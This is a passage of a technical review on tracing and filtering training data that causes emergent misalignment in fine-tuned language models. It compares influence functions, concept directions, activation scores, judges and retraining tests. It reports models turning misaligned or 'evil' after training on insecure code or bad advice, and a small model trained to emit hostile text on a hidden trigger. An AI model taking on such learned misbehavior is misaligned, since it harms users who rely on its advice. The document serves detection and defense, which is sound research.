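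Dividing by the gradient's length prevents a few examples with huge gradients from dominating the ranking. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also normalizes its scores for this reason. But an example with a tiny gradient can then outrank one that moves the model much more. When Sindlinger and colleagues traced facts to Wikipedia, 22% of the top results were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the normalization, which gives a single mention of a name more weight in a very short text.

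Restricting the gradients to adapter weights is the safest of these savings. If training changed only a LoRA adapter, removing an example can affect only the adapter, so gradients for the frozen weights are irrelevant. A rank-32 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 layer has 262,144 weights, one sixty-fourth as many as the layer itself. The scores then apply only to training with that adapter, and the examples could rank differently under full fine-tuning on the same data.

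*Follow the Gradient* combines several of these shortcuts in a method called SimpleLoRIF. It stores 64 numbers per layer, as LoRIF does, but leaves out curvature and computes gradients only for the last four transformer blocks, so the backward pass can stop early. The researchers used it to process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They argue that they don't need curvature because they are only ranking the examples, but curvature can change the ranking, as the case of A and B shows.

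They chose four blocks by testing how well the score identified math test problems that a model had newly learned to solve. Four blocks reached an AUC (a measure of separation explained below) of 0.684, two reached 0.65, and six or eight added little. This choice may not carry over to emergent misalignment. Grosse and colleagues found that the most abstract kinds of generalization were concentrated in the middle layers, and generalizing from insecure code to praise for Nazis is highly abstract.

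### Telling insecure code from secure code

*Follow the Gradient* then tested whether SimpleLoRIF could connect insecure code with the broader misbehavior it causes. The researchers used two models fine-tuned on insecure code, the Qwen model that Betley and colleagues had released and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from a later reproduction. They asked each model non-coding questions, had Claude 5 Opus review the answers, and kept the clearly misaligned ones. Then they scored 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 matched secure ones by their average gradient similarity to each model's misaligned answers.

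They report the results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. If two insecure examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and two secure ones score 0.5 and 0.3, the insecure example scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the secure examples tend to score higher.

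| Model that computes the gradients | Own harmful answers | Same test before fine-tuning | Harmful answers from the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.604 | 0.552 | 0.247 |
| Mistral | 0.865 | 0.431 | 0.832 |

The Mistral result is strong, especially since the secure and insecure examples look similar and the questions had nothing to do with code. The Qwen result is much weaker. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, deleting the higher-scoring half of the 12,000 examples would leave about 2,600 insecure ones using Qwen's scores and about 1,300 using Mistral's.

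There was almost no separation before fine-tuning, so this evidence suggests the method would not have identified the insecure code in advance. It also transferred unevenly between models. Mistral's gradients worked nearly as well with Qwen's harmful answers as with Mistral's own. But when Qwen's gradients were used with Mistral's answers, the secure example scored higher than the insecure one in three pairings out of four, so filtering by those scores would mostly remove secure code.

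Even the result for Mistral shows only an association. The two models had trained on only the insecure examples, so half of the examples could not be removed from the training data to test their effect. Another possible explanation is that, after a model has learned to write insecure code, its gradients separate code that resembles its training data from code that doesn't, whether or not that data caused the misbehavior. The near-chance results before fine-tuning are consistent with both explanations. A useful control would be a model trained on the educational version of the insecure code, which behaves normally in standard tests. If its gradients separated the two sets equally well, the separation would be weak evidence about misalignment.

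The researchers also did not retrain either model without the high-scoring examples. They did retrain in a separate experiment on ordinary post-training data, but that experiment targeted a different set of harmful answers.

### How reliable are influence functions?

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, but fine-tuning usually stops well before one. Away from a minimum, the training examples' gradients don't sum to zero, and the curvature matrix may have no usable inverse. The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant λ to the diagonal of the matrix, but this changes what the formula estimates.

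*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) shows that damped influence functions approximate the proximal Bregman response function rather than the effect of leave-one-out retraining. This function describes how the minimum of a modified objective moves when the weight given to a training example changes slightly. The modified objective replaces the training loss with a penalty for departing from the current model's predictions, plus another for moving far from its current weights. The current model is a minimum of this objective by construction, however briefly it has trained.

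This gives the calculation a sound basis, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to filter data. Retraining starts from the model as it was before fine-tuning and may produce a quite different model, while the new objective keeps the result close to the finished model. Grosse and colleagues checked their EK-FAC scores against this objective and left open how well it captures real training. They expected it to miss large reorganizations inside a network, for example.

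A second doubt is that influence estimates are fragile. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu and colleagues, 2020) found them fairly accurate in small image classifiers but often wrong in deep ones such as ResNet-50. The results also depended on the network's width, the regularization and the choice of test images. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues reran these experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023). According to Hong and colleagues' summary, they attributed part of the problem to how the estimates were evaluated. Mlodozeniec and colleagues later traced much of the mismatch between estimates and retraining results to randomness in training, which makes a single retrained model a poor standard for judging an estimate.

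Li, Le and colleagues allowed for this in a small test. They removed 50 examples, one at a time, from a set of 1,024 and retrained a small GPT-2 model with 50 pairs of seeds. The measured effects had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with LoRIF's scores and 0.36 with LoGRA's. The scores are clearly better than chance, but far from accurate enough to show that an individual example is responsible.

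Sindlinger and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of whether influential examples are relevant. They chose a property, such as being a sentence of the form "there are few cars", and trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with every sentence that had the property removed. They kept only the test cases that the full-corpus model got right and the other model got wrong, so the removed sentences must have mattered. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property.

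The share was as high as 86% for "there are" sentences, 51% for two other grammatical patterns, 35% for facts, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". A simple word-matching search scored 100% on reflexives. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three influence methods, and gradient similarity without curvature was the weakest. For two of the four grammatical patterns, the scores were useful only when the researchers contrasted a correct sentence with an incorrect one, which supports using contrasting answers in a misalignment query.

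Many of the apparent misses were still related to the test. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues report that Dai and colleagues tested such indirect evidence by removing it. Across 15 grammatical patterns, removing the most influential sentences that a filter had missed lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. An influential example that looks irrelevant is therefore not necessarily a mistake, which matters when the behavior has no obvious connection with the training data. However, these were small models trained from scratch, and Sindlinger and colleagues used only one seed.

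Li, Zhao and colleagues report the most pessimistic results for fine-tuned models. They trained LoRA adapters for 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on 20 harmful examples mixed with varying numbers of benign ones, then checked whether the example rated most influential for a harmful answer was itself harmful. When half of the data were harmful, the three influence methods picked a harmful example 82.5% to 95% of the time. With 230 benign examples, where a random pick would be harmful 8% of the time, they picked a harmful one 0.1% to 7.3% of the time for Llama and 10% to 21.2% for Mistral.

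They blame errors in the curvature, uncertain convergence and, more fundamentally, the weak connection between changes in the weights and changes in behavior. The first two can't fully explain the Llama result, because noise alone would not push accuracy from 8% down to 0.1%. Something must have systematically favored the benign examples. One possible cause is that these methods did not normalize the gradients, so a few benign examples with large gradients could have topped every list. If so, cosine similarity would avoid the worst of the problem, but the test didn't include it.

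A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal activations on the training example and the test example without using gradients, did better. In the mixture with 230 benign examples, the highest-scoring example was harmful 97.7% of the time for Llama and 96% for Mistral. Removing the harmful data requires finding more than one example, though, and for Mistral the 20 highest-scoring examples included on average only about three of the 20 harmful ones.

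## Scoring examples by activations, concept directions or reading them

The activation method that beat gradients in the Llama 2 and Mistral test compared each training example with one harmful answer. Researchers can also compare each example with a single direction that represents a trait, such as "evil", or ask another language model to read and rate each example. Comparing examples with a direction is much faster than computing an influence function, and rating them by reading requires no access to the fine-tuned model. But neither method estimates how the model would behave if it had been trained without the example, so both work only to the extent that influential examples resemble the trait or look harmful.

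### Building a concept direction

At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A concept direction is a vector in this space that points from text without a trait towards text with it. The standard recipe comes from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, and it requires only a plain-language description of the trait. The model answers the same questions under instructions that encourage the trait and under instructions that discourage it. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the direction is the difference between the two groups' means:

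v = (average activation on responses with the trait) − (average activation on responses without it)

Anything the two groups share, such as the subject of the questions, cancels out, as it does when researchers center judge scores within a question. To check that v affects behavior, researchers add it to the activations or subtract it from them while the model writes, as Wang and colleagues did with the toxic-persona feature.

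Rosser and Lee used a classifier instead. They had a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model write responses that would get the highest and lowest marks on a rubric for some behavior, then trained a logistic regression to tell the two sets of activations apart. A training document x gets the score

s(x) = ŵ · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the average activation on the document, μ is the average over all the training documents, and ŵ is the regression's direction, scaled to length 1. Subtracting μ shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The regression looks for whatever best separates the two sets, which could include a habit of phrasing in the synthetic responses that has little to do with the behavior.

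Both recipes need somebody to name the behavior. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, starts instead from an observed change. It takes 150 prompts that a model refused before a round of preference training and complied with afterwards, and averages the difference in activations between the new and old responses. This captures the change itself, but only after somebody has trained the model and found prompts that reveal the problem.

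To screen data before fine-tuning, the direction has to come from the original model and still represent the same trait after fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some evidence that directions persist in this way. It found that persona directions form early in pre-training, and that directions taken from pre-training checkpoints still steer the same traits after post-training. However, steering a trait is a different task from predicting which data will strengthen it.

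### Two cheap scores

Write a(x, y) for the model's average activation, at one layer, on response y to request x. The simplest score, the vector filter, is the projection of a training example onto the direction:

vector filter = v · a(x, y)

The *Persona Vectors* paper uses the projection difference, which subtracts the projection of the model's own response y′ to the same request:

projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

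The two can disagree about which example matters more. For example, an invented model might have only two activations and an "evil" direction v = (0.6, 0.8). In example A, a user asks for a villain's speech for a thriller, and the training response supplies a menacing one. In example B, a user asks how to explain a career gap, and the training response recommends claiming to have been a spy.

| Example | Activation on training response | Activation on model's own response | Vector filter | Projection difference |
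|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: villain's speech | (6, 3) | (5, 3) | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| B: career gap | (2, 3) | (2, −1) | 3.6 | 3.2 |

For A, the vector filter gives 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.0. The model's own speech projects to 5.4, so the difference is only 0.6. For B, the training response projects to 3.6 and the model's own, more honest suggestion to 0.4, so the difference is 3.2. The vector filter ranks the villain's speech first because the request was for evil-sounding text. But the model would have written much the same speech anyway, so training on it teaches the model little. The projection difference ranks the career advice first because that advice departs much further from what the model would have said.

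This correction takes extra compute because the model must generate a response to every training request. If it generates only one response per request, the score depends partly on chance.

### Concept Influence

The gradient-based alternative is a method called Concept Influence, from the February 2026 paper *Concept Influence*. It puts the concept-direction query described earlier, v · a(x), into the influence formula:

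score(z) = −∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and x is a test input. The paper leaves out the minus sign, which is kept here so that a positive score still marks an example that strengthens the concept. For x, the researchers used the fine-tuned model's answers that a judge rated most evil. Using the top five instead of the top one made little difference.

The same paper shows that the two cheap scores are simplified versions of this formula. Let J be the Jacobian, a table of how much each activation at the chosen layer changes with each weight, and let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to those activations. The chain rule then gives

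∇(v · a(x)) = J_testᵀ v

∇L(z) = J_trainᵀ g

The second line covers only the weights up to the chosen layer. Later weights also affect the loss, but they can't affect the concept's activation, so they add nothing to the score once the curvature is removed.

Replacing the curvature matrix H with the identity reduces the score to

−vᵀ M g, where M = J_test J_trainᵀ

Setting M to the identity as well leaves −v · g, where −g points in the direction that would make the training response more probable. If we can reasonably replace −g with a(x, y) − a(x, y′), the activations on the training response minus those on the model's own response, we get the projection difference. Dropping the a(x, y′) term gives the vector filter.

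Replacing M with the identity is the most serious approximation for emergent misalignment. M describes how a change to the weights, made to fit a training example, carries over to the test input. Setting it to the identity assumes that a change to the activations on an arithmetic problem carries over unchanged to a question about revenge. It also removes the test input from the formula, even though emergent misalignment is puzzling because training on one kind of prompt changes behavior on another. Substituting a difference in activations for −g is also a heuristic, because the most useful small change to the activations may not point towards those of a different, complete response.

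### Testing the scores by retraining

*Concept Influence* trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the half-flawed mixtures described earlier, which cover opinions, medical advice, insecure code and grade-school math. It ranked the examples by each method, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring ones, retrained on the rest, and had a judge rate how evil or sycophantic the new models were.

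Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting with Qwen and the "evil" trait. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The scores that take less compute also did better than influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the flawed data resembles the test questions.

They did worse on the math mistakes. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples. The projection difference did better but was less reliable than the gradient-based methods. One would expect this from treating M as the identity, since an arithmetic mistake can affect answers about revenge only if the training carries over between very different prompts.

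For sycophancy in Qwen, Concept Influence and the projection difference outperformed influence functions on every dataset, and the projection difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice. The researchers suggest that this is because the original model was already sycophantic about 5% of the time, so comparing its own response with the training response helps identify examples that would make it more sycophantic. Influence functions also did worse than the concept-based methods on Llama. Training on insecure code did not make Llama misaligned, so there was nothing to trace.

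In *Concept Influence*, training on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of the data could produce a more evil model than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the evil score rose from about 1% to about 10%, according to the researchers' summary of the paper. But half of the full dataset was benign, and a good ranking puts most of those examples at the bottom. Some of the increase may therefore come from removing benign examples rather than from finding bad ones with unusually strong effects. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained on a random sample of only the insecure examples.

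The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to group the training examples by feature, and removed whole groups instead of single examples. Removing groups chosen by Concept Influence changed the evil score more than removing groups chosen by influence functions. One reason may be that Concept Influence scores were more concentrated. The top fifth of its features covered about 70% of the training examples, compared with about 50% for influence functions.

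### How long the scores take

The researchers timed each method on 1,000 examples of misaligned opinions. The last column scales these times up to the 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, assuming examples of similar length.

| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples | Time for 5,900 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 | 6 minutes |
| Projection difference | 142 | 14 minutes |
| Influence function | 1,161 | 1.9 hours |
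| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 1.9 hours |

The figures for the two gradient methods leave out computing and inverting the curvature matrix, so the true gap is larger. On the other hand, the researchers computed gradients one example at a time. SimpleLoRIF, the simplified gradient method described earlier, took about 31 GPU-seconds per 1,000 examples. The comparison is rough because the hardware and texts were different, but it suggests that gradients without curvature don't have to be 20 times slower than projections.

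Goodfire reports costs for a much larger job, 378,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Scoring them took 12 hours of H100 time (about $30) with activations and 128 hours (about $320) with gradients, while a language-model judge cost $500. The $30 doesn't include building the direction, so activation scoring is cheap for a large dataset only if the direction is easy to get. To find their 150 prompts, the researchers tried 8,000, sampling 100 responses to each from two models, with and without an added formatting instruction. This produced 3.2 million responses for a judge to score, about four times as many as in the dataset.

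### Distance from toxic features

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, use directions from a sparse autoencoder. Their method follows from their explanation of emergent misalignment. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. If fine-tuning pushes the activations by an amount α along the direction for insecure code, the activity of another feature j changes by about

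α × (cosine similarity between feature j and the insecure-code feature)

Strengthening insecure code would therefore also strengthen any toxic feature that lies nearby.

To find toxic features, the researchers ran very toxic and non-toxic texts through the model and picked the 100 features whose activity correlated most strongly with toxicity. They did the same for insecure and secure code. In Gemma-2 2B, the insecure-code features had an average cosine similarity of 0.21 with their closest toxic features, compared with 0.05 for the secure-code features. Across the three Gemma sizes, models with greater similarity gave more misaligned answers. The pattern does not extend to other model families. Llama-3.1 8B had the greatest similarity, 0.30, but gave only 35 misaligned answers, compared with 97 for Gemma-2 2B.

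For filtering, they mixed secure and insecure code, measured how close the model's activation on each sample was to the toxic features, and removed the closest half of the samples. This is in effect a vector filter with toxicity as the trait. They compared this filter with removing a random half and, for the smaller model, with filtering by a language-model judge.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, Gemma-2 2B | Misaligned answers, Gemma-2 9B | Perplexity on insecure code, 2B |
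|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 87 | 62 | 1.705 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 53 | 1.766 |
| Filtered by judge | 59 | – | 1.820 |
| Half nearest to toxic features removed | 57 | 27 | 1.760 |

The drop from 87 to 57 misaligned answers is the 34.5% reduction the paper reports. It is much larger than the effect of random removal, and the 9B model's reduction is larger still, at 56%. But the 2B results don't show that the method beats a judge, because the two differ by only two answers, and chance variation in a count of this size is around seven. When the researchers trained the 2B model on secure code alone, it gave 56 misaligned answers, so both filters probably removed most of the effect of the insecure code.

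The perplexity column shows how poorly each model predicts a text, so perplexity should rise as a filter removes more insecure code from the training data. It rose most with the judge and was about the same with the toxic-feature filter as with random removal. This suggests that the toxic-feature filter kept roughly as much insecure code as a random cut would have, yet it reduced misalignment as much as the judge did. If so, it was selecting for something closer to an example's influence on misalignment than to whether its code was insecure. The share of insecure examples among those it removed would show whether this is right.

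The word "toxic" has a narrow meaning here. When Minegishi and colleagues checked which words the toxic features made more probable, they found mostly swear words. A model can give malicious advice politely, so these features may not detect data that encourages such advice. The researchers also acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational, since they did not move the features closer together or further apart to see whether misalignment changed.

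### Reading the examples

The most obvious way to find bad training data is to read it, and a language model can read a whole dataset. Some researchers use a classifier built for the purpose, such as WildGuard, but its safe-or-unsafe label is of little use when every example is bad. WildGuard labeled all of Paulo and colleagues' bad advice unsafe, so they ranked the examples by the probability it gave that label.

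Others give a general-purpose model a rubric. Paulo and colleagues had a judge score each piece of advice on wrongness, potential for harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and the confidence of the response. Rosser and Lee told their judge to ignore a document's subject and look for response patterns, such as accepting a flawed premise or avoiding disagreement, that could indirectly encourage a behavior. The judge scored each document from −5 (works against the behavior) to 5 (reinforces it), with 0 for most ordinary tasks.

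The rubric affects which examples the judge can catch. In the comparison by Minegishi and colleagues, the judge rated how dangerous each piece of code was, but its categories were violence and hate, sexual content, and criminal planning. It was also told to ignore code that was merely buggy or poorly written. One of their typical insecure examples gives every user of a computer full access to a log file, which a reader could easily dismiss as poorly written code. A judge with a rubric about security holes would have been a tougher baseline for the toxic features.

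Developers need something to check a rubric against when they refine it. Rosser and Lee adjusted theirs on 100 documents until their cheaper judge's scores resembled those of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. Agreement between the two judges can't show whether either one identifies the documents that change the trained model.

A judge could recognize bad content but miss an example's influence on the model. If it reads only the responses, it can't distinguish the insecure dataset from the educational one. Showing it the user's request would fix that problem, but the judge would still lack information about what the model would have said without training, how many similar examples the dataset contains, and which model will be trained on it. Paulo and colleagues found that two models' influence scores for the same career advice could be negatively correlated. A judge's ranking is the same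 for every model, so it can't match both.

### Predicting the effect of a whole dataset

*Alignment Forecasting* tests whether language models can predict the effect of training data by reading it. Its more than 5,000 questions each ask whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a failure such as deception or sycophancy. Frontier models that were simply shown 100 training examples and asked for a probability had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Models did worse than chance when forecasting their own behavior after training.

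A more structured approach reached 0.80. An agent searches the dataset and writes a report on any corrupting patterns, and a reader then scores how coherently the data pushes towards each failure. A logistic regression combines these scores with how often each failure appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model already showed it. The highest of the reader's scores was also used to measure how broadly the data corrupts the model, and it correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that appeared.

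With these scores, a classifier also flagged individual harmful examples that it had missed without them and that OpenAI's own fine-tuning filter had missed too. The improvement came partly from information outside the text, because the regression had learned from the results of real training runs. That is probably why the structured forecaster did much better than a frontier model asked to judge from the examples alone.

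### Choosing a method

The methods differ in the access they require and in how they are likely to fail.

| Method | What it needs | Named trait? | Usable before fine-tuning? | Likely to fail when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Gradients from the fine-tuned model, judged answers | No | Not reliably | The wording of the answers dominates the query |
| Concept Influence | Gradients from the fine-tuned model, a direction | Usually | No | The direction misses the behavior |
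| Projection difference | Activations, a generated response per example | Usually | Yes | The data is far from the test questions |
| Vector filter or toxic features | Activations | Usually | Yes | The subject only sounds like the trait |
| Judge or classifier | The text | Yes | Yes | The harm isn't visible in the text |

Sometimes a direction can be found without naming the trait. In a small experiment in *Concept Influence*, the researchers trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to produce hostile text whenever a trigger appeared. They compared the model's features before and after this training and used the new features as concept directions. Although the method used no information about the trigger, these directions separated examples that contained it from ordinary ones with a score of up to 0.946, where chance was 0.5. A crude trigger in a tiny model is much easier to detect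 than a general shift in character, but the approach could help when nobody knows what to look for.

A developer who fine-tunes a model through an online service, without access to its weights, can do little except read the data. Reading is also a sensible start when the harm is obvious. In Rosser and Lee's test on risky financial advice, a judge was the most accurate method. A developer who has the weights can screen data before training with the projection difference, which takes little computation, provided the feared behavior resembles the data. If the two look unrelated, as math mistakes and evil do, gradients are worth the extra computation.

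Filtering out most of the data with a score that takes little compute, then computing gradients only for the rest, saves time but could discard examples that the gradients would have ranked near the top. In *Concept Influence*, two such scores, the vector filter and the projection difference, agreed more closely with each other than with influence functions.

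## Removing the flagged examples and training again

A score, whether it comes from gradients, activations or a reader, is an untested prediction about how the model would behave if it were trained without the flagged examples. The decisive test is to delete the highest-scoring examples, train again and see whether the new model misbehaves less. Retraining measures the effect of deleting the whole group at once, which labels and scores for single examples cannot establish.

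### How to run the test

1. Fine-tune the starting model on the full dataset with several seeds, and measure the misalignment rate M.
2. Score every example and sort the examples by score.
3. Build three smaller datasets, each missing k examples: the k highest-scoring, the k lowest-scoring, and k picked at random.
4. Fine-tune the starting model on each of these datasets, again with several seeds, and give every model the same questions.

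If the ranking is any good, the rates should come out in this order:

M(highest removed) < M(random removed) < M(lowest removed)

The random cut shows how much of any fall comes from having less data. The cut from the bottom makes the test more sensitive. Both ends lose k examples, so the effect of a smaller dataset cancels in the gap between them:

G = M(lowest removed) − M(highest removed)

A ranking that carries no information should give a G of about zero.

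Step 4 goes back to the starting model because further training can repair a misaligned model regardless of what the filter removed. Continuing to train the misaligned model on the filtered data would be quicker, but the result could be misleading. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) started with Qwen models that had a misalignment rate of 28.5% after training on bad medical advice mixed with ordinary chat, and trained them for another 107 updates. The rate fell to 14.9% when the extra data was more ordinary chat, and to about 2.4% when it was correct medical advice. An investigator who tested a filter this way would credit it with an improvement that almost any benign data would have produced.

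The number of seeds matters too. Epifano trained three models per condition, and the three trained on unfiltered data had rates of 28.2%, 29.6% and 27.6%. Deleting a random quarter of the bad advice lowered the average by 1.7 points, with a 95% interval from a 5.4-point fall to a 2.0-point rise. Three runs can easily miss an effect of a few points. But more runs cost money, and Rosser and Lee found that retraining took more time and money than all of their scoring methods.

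Testing a ranking on the same groups of examples that helped to choose the method can also be misleading. Epifano tried to predict how much less probable 71 misaligned answers would become after deleting a group of 685 examples and retraining. On the ten groups used for development, six of which were slices of an earlier gradient ranking, the best influence method had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the measured effects. On 20 new random groups, its correlation was −0.05, and no method reached the pass mark of 0.5.

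That result counts only weakly against the score, because the true labels also failed, with a correlation of 0.04. A random group of 685 examples from a half-bad dataset contains about 342 bad ones, give or take 13, so there was very little difference between groups to predict. The target was also dominated by a single question about gender roles, which accounted for 67 of the 71 answers. Deleting the top-ranked examples changes the data much more than deleting a random group does, so a score that fails on random groups could still pass that easier test, though the 0.87 is not evidence that it would.

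### Half bad advice, half ordinary chat

Rosser and Lee gave the clearest demonstration that filtering can work. They mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice from Turner and colleagues' dataset with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, but training on the conversations alone did not, so they knew in advance that deleting the financial advice would remove the misbehavior. For each scoring method, they deleted the 6,000 highest-scoring examples, retrained, sampled 100 answers to each of eight standard questions, and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

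| How they chose the 6,000 examples to delete | Bad advice deleted | Bad advice left | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

The probe is the logistic regression on activations described in the last section. Filtering deleted as many examples as there were bad ones, so each piece of bad advice it missed meant that it deleted an ordinary conversation instead. Filtering by EK-FAC, for instance, deleted 1,751 ordinary conversations, or 29% of the harmless data.

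The judge found 97.3% of the bad advice, and none of the 800 answers from the retrained model counted as misaligned. That is the best result this test can show, although a true rate of up to about 0.4% could also produce a zero. The remaining 163 examples may still do harm, since Dubiński and colleagues found that diluting flawed data with benign data can leave misalignment that returns when a prompt contains the right cues.

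This test was easy for the judge in two ways. First, the bad half was all about money and the benign half was general chat, so the judge could classify most examples by subject alone, even though it was instructed to ignore the subject. The test would have been harder if the benign half had been sound financial advice. Second, Rosser and Lee deleted exactly as many examples as were bad. Someone with a real dataset doesn't know that number, and deleting only 3,000 would have left at least 3,000 bad examples in place, however good the ranking was.

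The random cut is the baseline for reading the table. It lowered the rate by 4.8 points even though it left the proportion of bad advice at half, probably because the model trained on half as much data. The EK-FAC cut lowered the rate by 6.6 points, 1.8 more than the random cut. That difference is within the range of chance, because the standard error of a difference between two models with 800 answers each is about 1.7 points here. EK-FAC identified 1,230 more bad examples than random selection did, but this had no clear benefit.

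### Why fewer bad examples gave more misalignment

Filtering by EK-FAC left less bad advice in the data than filtering by activations (29% versus 32%), yet the misalignment rate after retraining was twice as high. That 6-point gap is about four standard errors, so the random sampling of answers is unlikely to explain it.

The activation method, which Rosser and Lee adapted from Goodfire's, looks at how fine-tuning has changed the model's activations on each training example:

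score(x) = v̂ · [h₁(x) − h₀(x)]

Here h₀(x) and h₁(x) are the model's average activations on example x before and after fine-tuning. The direction v̂ is the difference h₁ − h₀ averaged over prompts that bring out the misbehavior, then scaled to length 1. An example scores highly if fine-tuning moved the model's activations on it in the same direction as on those prompts.

Perhaps this score was better at finding the *strong* bad examples, and left behind 1,942 weak ones while the EK-FAC cut left 1,751 strong ones. That would count against the EK-FAC influence function, since influence functions are meant to estimate strength. It could happen if the query was poor. Paulo and colleagues built theirs to contrast good answers with bad ones, while Rosser and Lee mention only a set of target queries. Rosser and Lee's EK-FAC scores certainly separated good advice from bad less well. If the scores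 of good and bad examples follow bell curves of equal width, catching 70.8% of the bad advice with a cut that splits the data in half corresponds to an AUC of about 0.78. Paulo and colleagues' EK-FAC scores had an AUC of 0.92 on a mixture of good and bad advice, where subject was presumably less of a clue.

The two cuts also removed different harmless conversations, and those that remained may have differed in how well they counteracted the bad advice.

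Chance variation in training is one possible explanation. Rosser and Lee report one misalignment rate per method and no spread across seeds. In the data left by three of their methods, 24% to 32% of the advice was bad, close to the 25% at which Wang and colleagues first saw misalignment in their health mixtures. If the finance data has a threshold near that level, small differences between datasets or runs could change the rate a lot. But thresholds vary. When Epifano deleted half of the bad medical advice, a third of what remained was bad, and the misalignment rate fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%.

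One could separate these explanations by training on the bad advice left after the EK-FAC cut together with the conversations left after the activation cut, then on the opposite pairing, with a dozen seeds each. If the high rate follows the bad advice, the difference lies in which bad examples survived. Until somebody does this, the safest conclusion is that the number of bad examples left in a dataset is a poor guide to how misaligned the resulting model will be.

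### A better classifier can be a slightly worse filter

Paulo and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect, and theirs is less likely to be due to chance. On their mixture of half good and half bad advice, WildGuard separated the halves better than EK-FAC did, with AUCs of 0.9998 and 0.9171. But when they removed the highest-scoring fifth of the data and retrained, filtering with EK-FAC led to slightly lower misalignment rates than filtering with WildGuard. EK-FAC also had the advantage at the other end, where removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised the rate slightly more than it did with WildGuard.

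An AUC measures the quality of the whole ranking, but removing one fifth of the examples uses only one end of it. At both ends, 96% of EK-FAC's choices had the expected label, compared with 100% of WildGuard's. Out of every 100 examples, the WildGuard cut therefore removes 20 bad ones, and 30 of the remaining 80 (37.5%) are bad. The EK-FAC cut removes about 19 bad ones, so 38.5% of the remaining examples are bad. This difference of one percentage point is small enough that picking more influential bad examples can make up for it.

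EK-FAC's advantage should disappear when more data is removed. Under the bell-curve assumption, deleting the highest-scoring half of a 12,000-example mixture would leave about 980 of the 6,000 bad examples with EK-FAC's AUC and about 40 with WildGuard's. Rosser and Lee made this kind of cut, and the method based on reading the text won easily. Removing all the bad data therefore requires a good classifier, while influence scores are more useful when only some of it can be removed.

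Epifano reached a similar conclusion on a mixture of bad medical advice and chat, by correcting the highest-ranked examples instead of deleting them. Correcting the 685 examples that a judge rated most harmful lowered the misalignment rate to 22.3%. Correcting the 685 with the highest influence scores lowered it to 25.1%, no better than the 24.8% from correcting 685 pieces of bad advice at random, partly because 159 of the influential examples were harmless. The judge's scores cost a few dollars, while the attribution stage took 12 hours on an H100.

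### When all of the advice is bad

Paulo and colleagues ran their main experiments on OLMo 3 7B with the 5,900 pieces of career advice, which are all bad, so only differences among bad examples can matter. They removed a fifth of the data, chosen in several ways, and trained 12 models for each version.

| Fifth removed from the career data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
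| Most influential (EK-FAC) | about 40% |
| Least influential (EK-FAC) | almost 55% |
| Most harmful (WildGuard) | no significant change |
| Least harmful (WildGuard) | about 47% |

The influence scores pass the test. The three rates are in the right order, and the gap G is close to 15 points, compared with a couple of points for WildGuard. The sampling error for 12 models is about 0.7 of a point, so even the smaller shift, from 45% to 40%, is hard to attribute to random variation in the answers. Ranking the examples by length or training loss predicted little or nothing. The influence scores also gave a wider gap than WildGuard's on bad car advice and bad educational advice. In all ten Qwen and Llama models tested with gradient similarity, removing the most influential fifth of the examples led to a lower rate than removing the least influential fifth.

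Still, this is a weak remedy. A developer who deleted the 1,180 examples flagged as most responsible and trained again would have a model that gives misaligned answers 40% of the time.

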